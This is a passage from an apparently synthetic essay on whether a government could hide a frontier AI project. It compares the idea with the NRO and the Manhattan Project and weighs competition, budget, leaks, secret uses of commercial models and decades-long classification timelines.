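| Adversaries | Could observe launches and knew the satellites existed | Could watch data centers from orbit and try to steal models | Partly inference |
| Congress | A few senior members, mostly by custom | Committees, their leaders or the four party leaders, by law | Known |

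Private competition is probably the most important difference. When the NRO developed a better camera, no company was about to sell photographs of the same quality. Anthropic and OpenAI each found cryptographic weaknesses, working separately and apparently within months of each other. A secret government project could keep its name secret and still lose its advantage if a company reached the same result and published it. Anthropic also warns in the joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

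Competitors would also be well placed to notice a secret project, because AI companies try to hire the same people and buy the same chips. If fifty prominent researchers stopped publishing and turned down every job offer, their former colleagues would probably guess that something was happening, though this is inference. A government could make the researchers' involvement less obvious by leaving them in their old jobs. Staff at a company that was already secretive would also attract less attention.

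A frontier AI organization's cost would be harder to hide than the NRO's. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) calculates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's total intelligence request for fiscal year 2025, classified and unclassified, was $101.6 billion. An AI project on that scale would nearly double the request. The few legislators who knew about it would have to persuade hundreds of others to approve an enormous sum for a vaguely described purpose. The project would need much less money at the start if it rented computing power from a company that had already paid for its data centers.

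Employees may be the biggest risk to secrecy. Mills's sources talked because they thought the models were dangerous and feared that executives would put profit first. Staff of a classified program would have passed stricter vetting and could go to prison for talking, so we can't infer from the article how often they would leak. But they could have the same fears, and they would have fewer outsiders to consult.

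Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the staff of a government project a formal way to dissent. A representative would raise employees' concerns for them so that they could stay anonymous, and the project would have to resolve each concern instead of just recording it. She also wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, and a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to block the training of new models. She proposes these measures for safety, but they could also help a project keep its secrets, because employees whose warnings get a serious answer have less reason to go to a reporter.

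Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, once the Pentagon's chief AI officer, oppose a secret project mainly because they think it would defeat its own purpose. They argue that people adopt technology they trust, and that nothing would make Americans more suspicious of AI than secret, centralized development by the military. As a warning, they cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with weapons. They also think trying to keep knowledge about AI secret would fail, because the main ideas have spread around the world since 2017. They would prefer a project like Apollo, which was public and run by civilians.

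These are good reasons for a government not to hide an AI project, but a government that disagreed could still try. The spread of knowledge makes it hard to keep methods secret, but it has less effect on whether officials can avoid admitting that an office exists.

Anyone hiding a project would also have to do it during a public argument about whether there should be one. One call for a program like the Manhattan Project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which wanted Congress to set one up to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual work. In June 2026 the R Street Institute argued the opposite in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October the journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass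 destruction that the government should take from "oligarchs". Reporters and legislators today already know what to look for, whereas in 1961 few people were asking whether the government should have a satellite reconnaissance agency.

### Secret uses of a public technology

A government might not need a secret frontier organization. Armed forces depend on electricity, steel and computer chips, but governments openly buy most of these from ordinary companies. They classify the last steps, such as the design of a stealth bomber. AI could work the same way. An agency could run a commercial model on its own computers and add classified data, special tools and instructions for a particular task, and it would have to hide only that task.

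A government agency could hide its use of a well-known company's frontier model much more easily than it could hide a frontier developer. The agency would need few specialists and no giant data center for training, and it could pay for the work from an existing budget. An unacknowledged special access program would suit this work well.

The argument depends on how much an agency has to add to a general model to make it a weapon. The government can leave the model itself in public hands if weaponizing it takes a great deal of secret data and software, but needs to protect it if simple instructions are enough to make it do serious damage. A rival who stole a finished frontier model could also avoid the expense of the enormous number of chips needed to train one.

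The cryptographic discoveries suggest that some models are closer to the second case. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and strengthened safeguards against using them to develop new attacks. They evidently thought that others with access to the models might repeat the work. But a government can guard a model without denying that its developer exists. The companies kept the models to themselves but made this information public under their own names.

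### Are decades the right measure?

The Pentagon still expects to keep secrets for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Special Access Records to Stay Classified at Least 40 Years* describes 2013 guidance that normally keeps a special access program's documents classified until the end of their fortieth year. Under that guidance, a memo founding a secret AI program in 2027 would become public at the end of 2067, unless officials extended the period.

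Forecasts of when AI will bring about major change range from 2027 to about 2050. If a secret AI agency founded in 2027 followed the NRO's timetable, a newspaper would first print its name in 2036 and the government would acknowledge it in 2058. The agency would be an open secret for about 14 years before a change in 2050, which would give people time to debate it, but if the earliest forecasts are right, the change would be over before the name was published.

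Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030. If he is right, an organization would need to hide for only about three years, as long as the Manhattan Project did. It could employ more than a thousand people, have several leaks and a visible data center, and still build superintelligence before the government had to acknowledge it.

Even a briefly kept secret can also be valuable, because an AI capability may not stay exclusive for long. Commercial satellites took decades to match Corona's photographs, but a secret model might lose its lead as soon as a competitor finished training its next model. The organization behind the secret model could stay unacknowledged for decades afterwards, but by then the secret would be mainly of historical interest.

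A more useful question is whether people learn about a capability in time to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, work they had originally expected to take several years. For a bank or hospital that has to do the same work, learning about the cryptographic weaknesses six months late could matter far more than when a government admits that a particular office exists.
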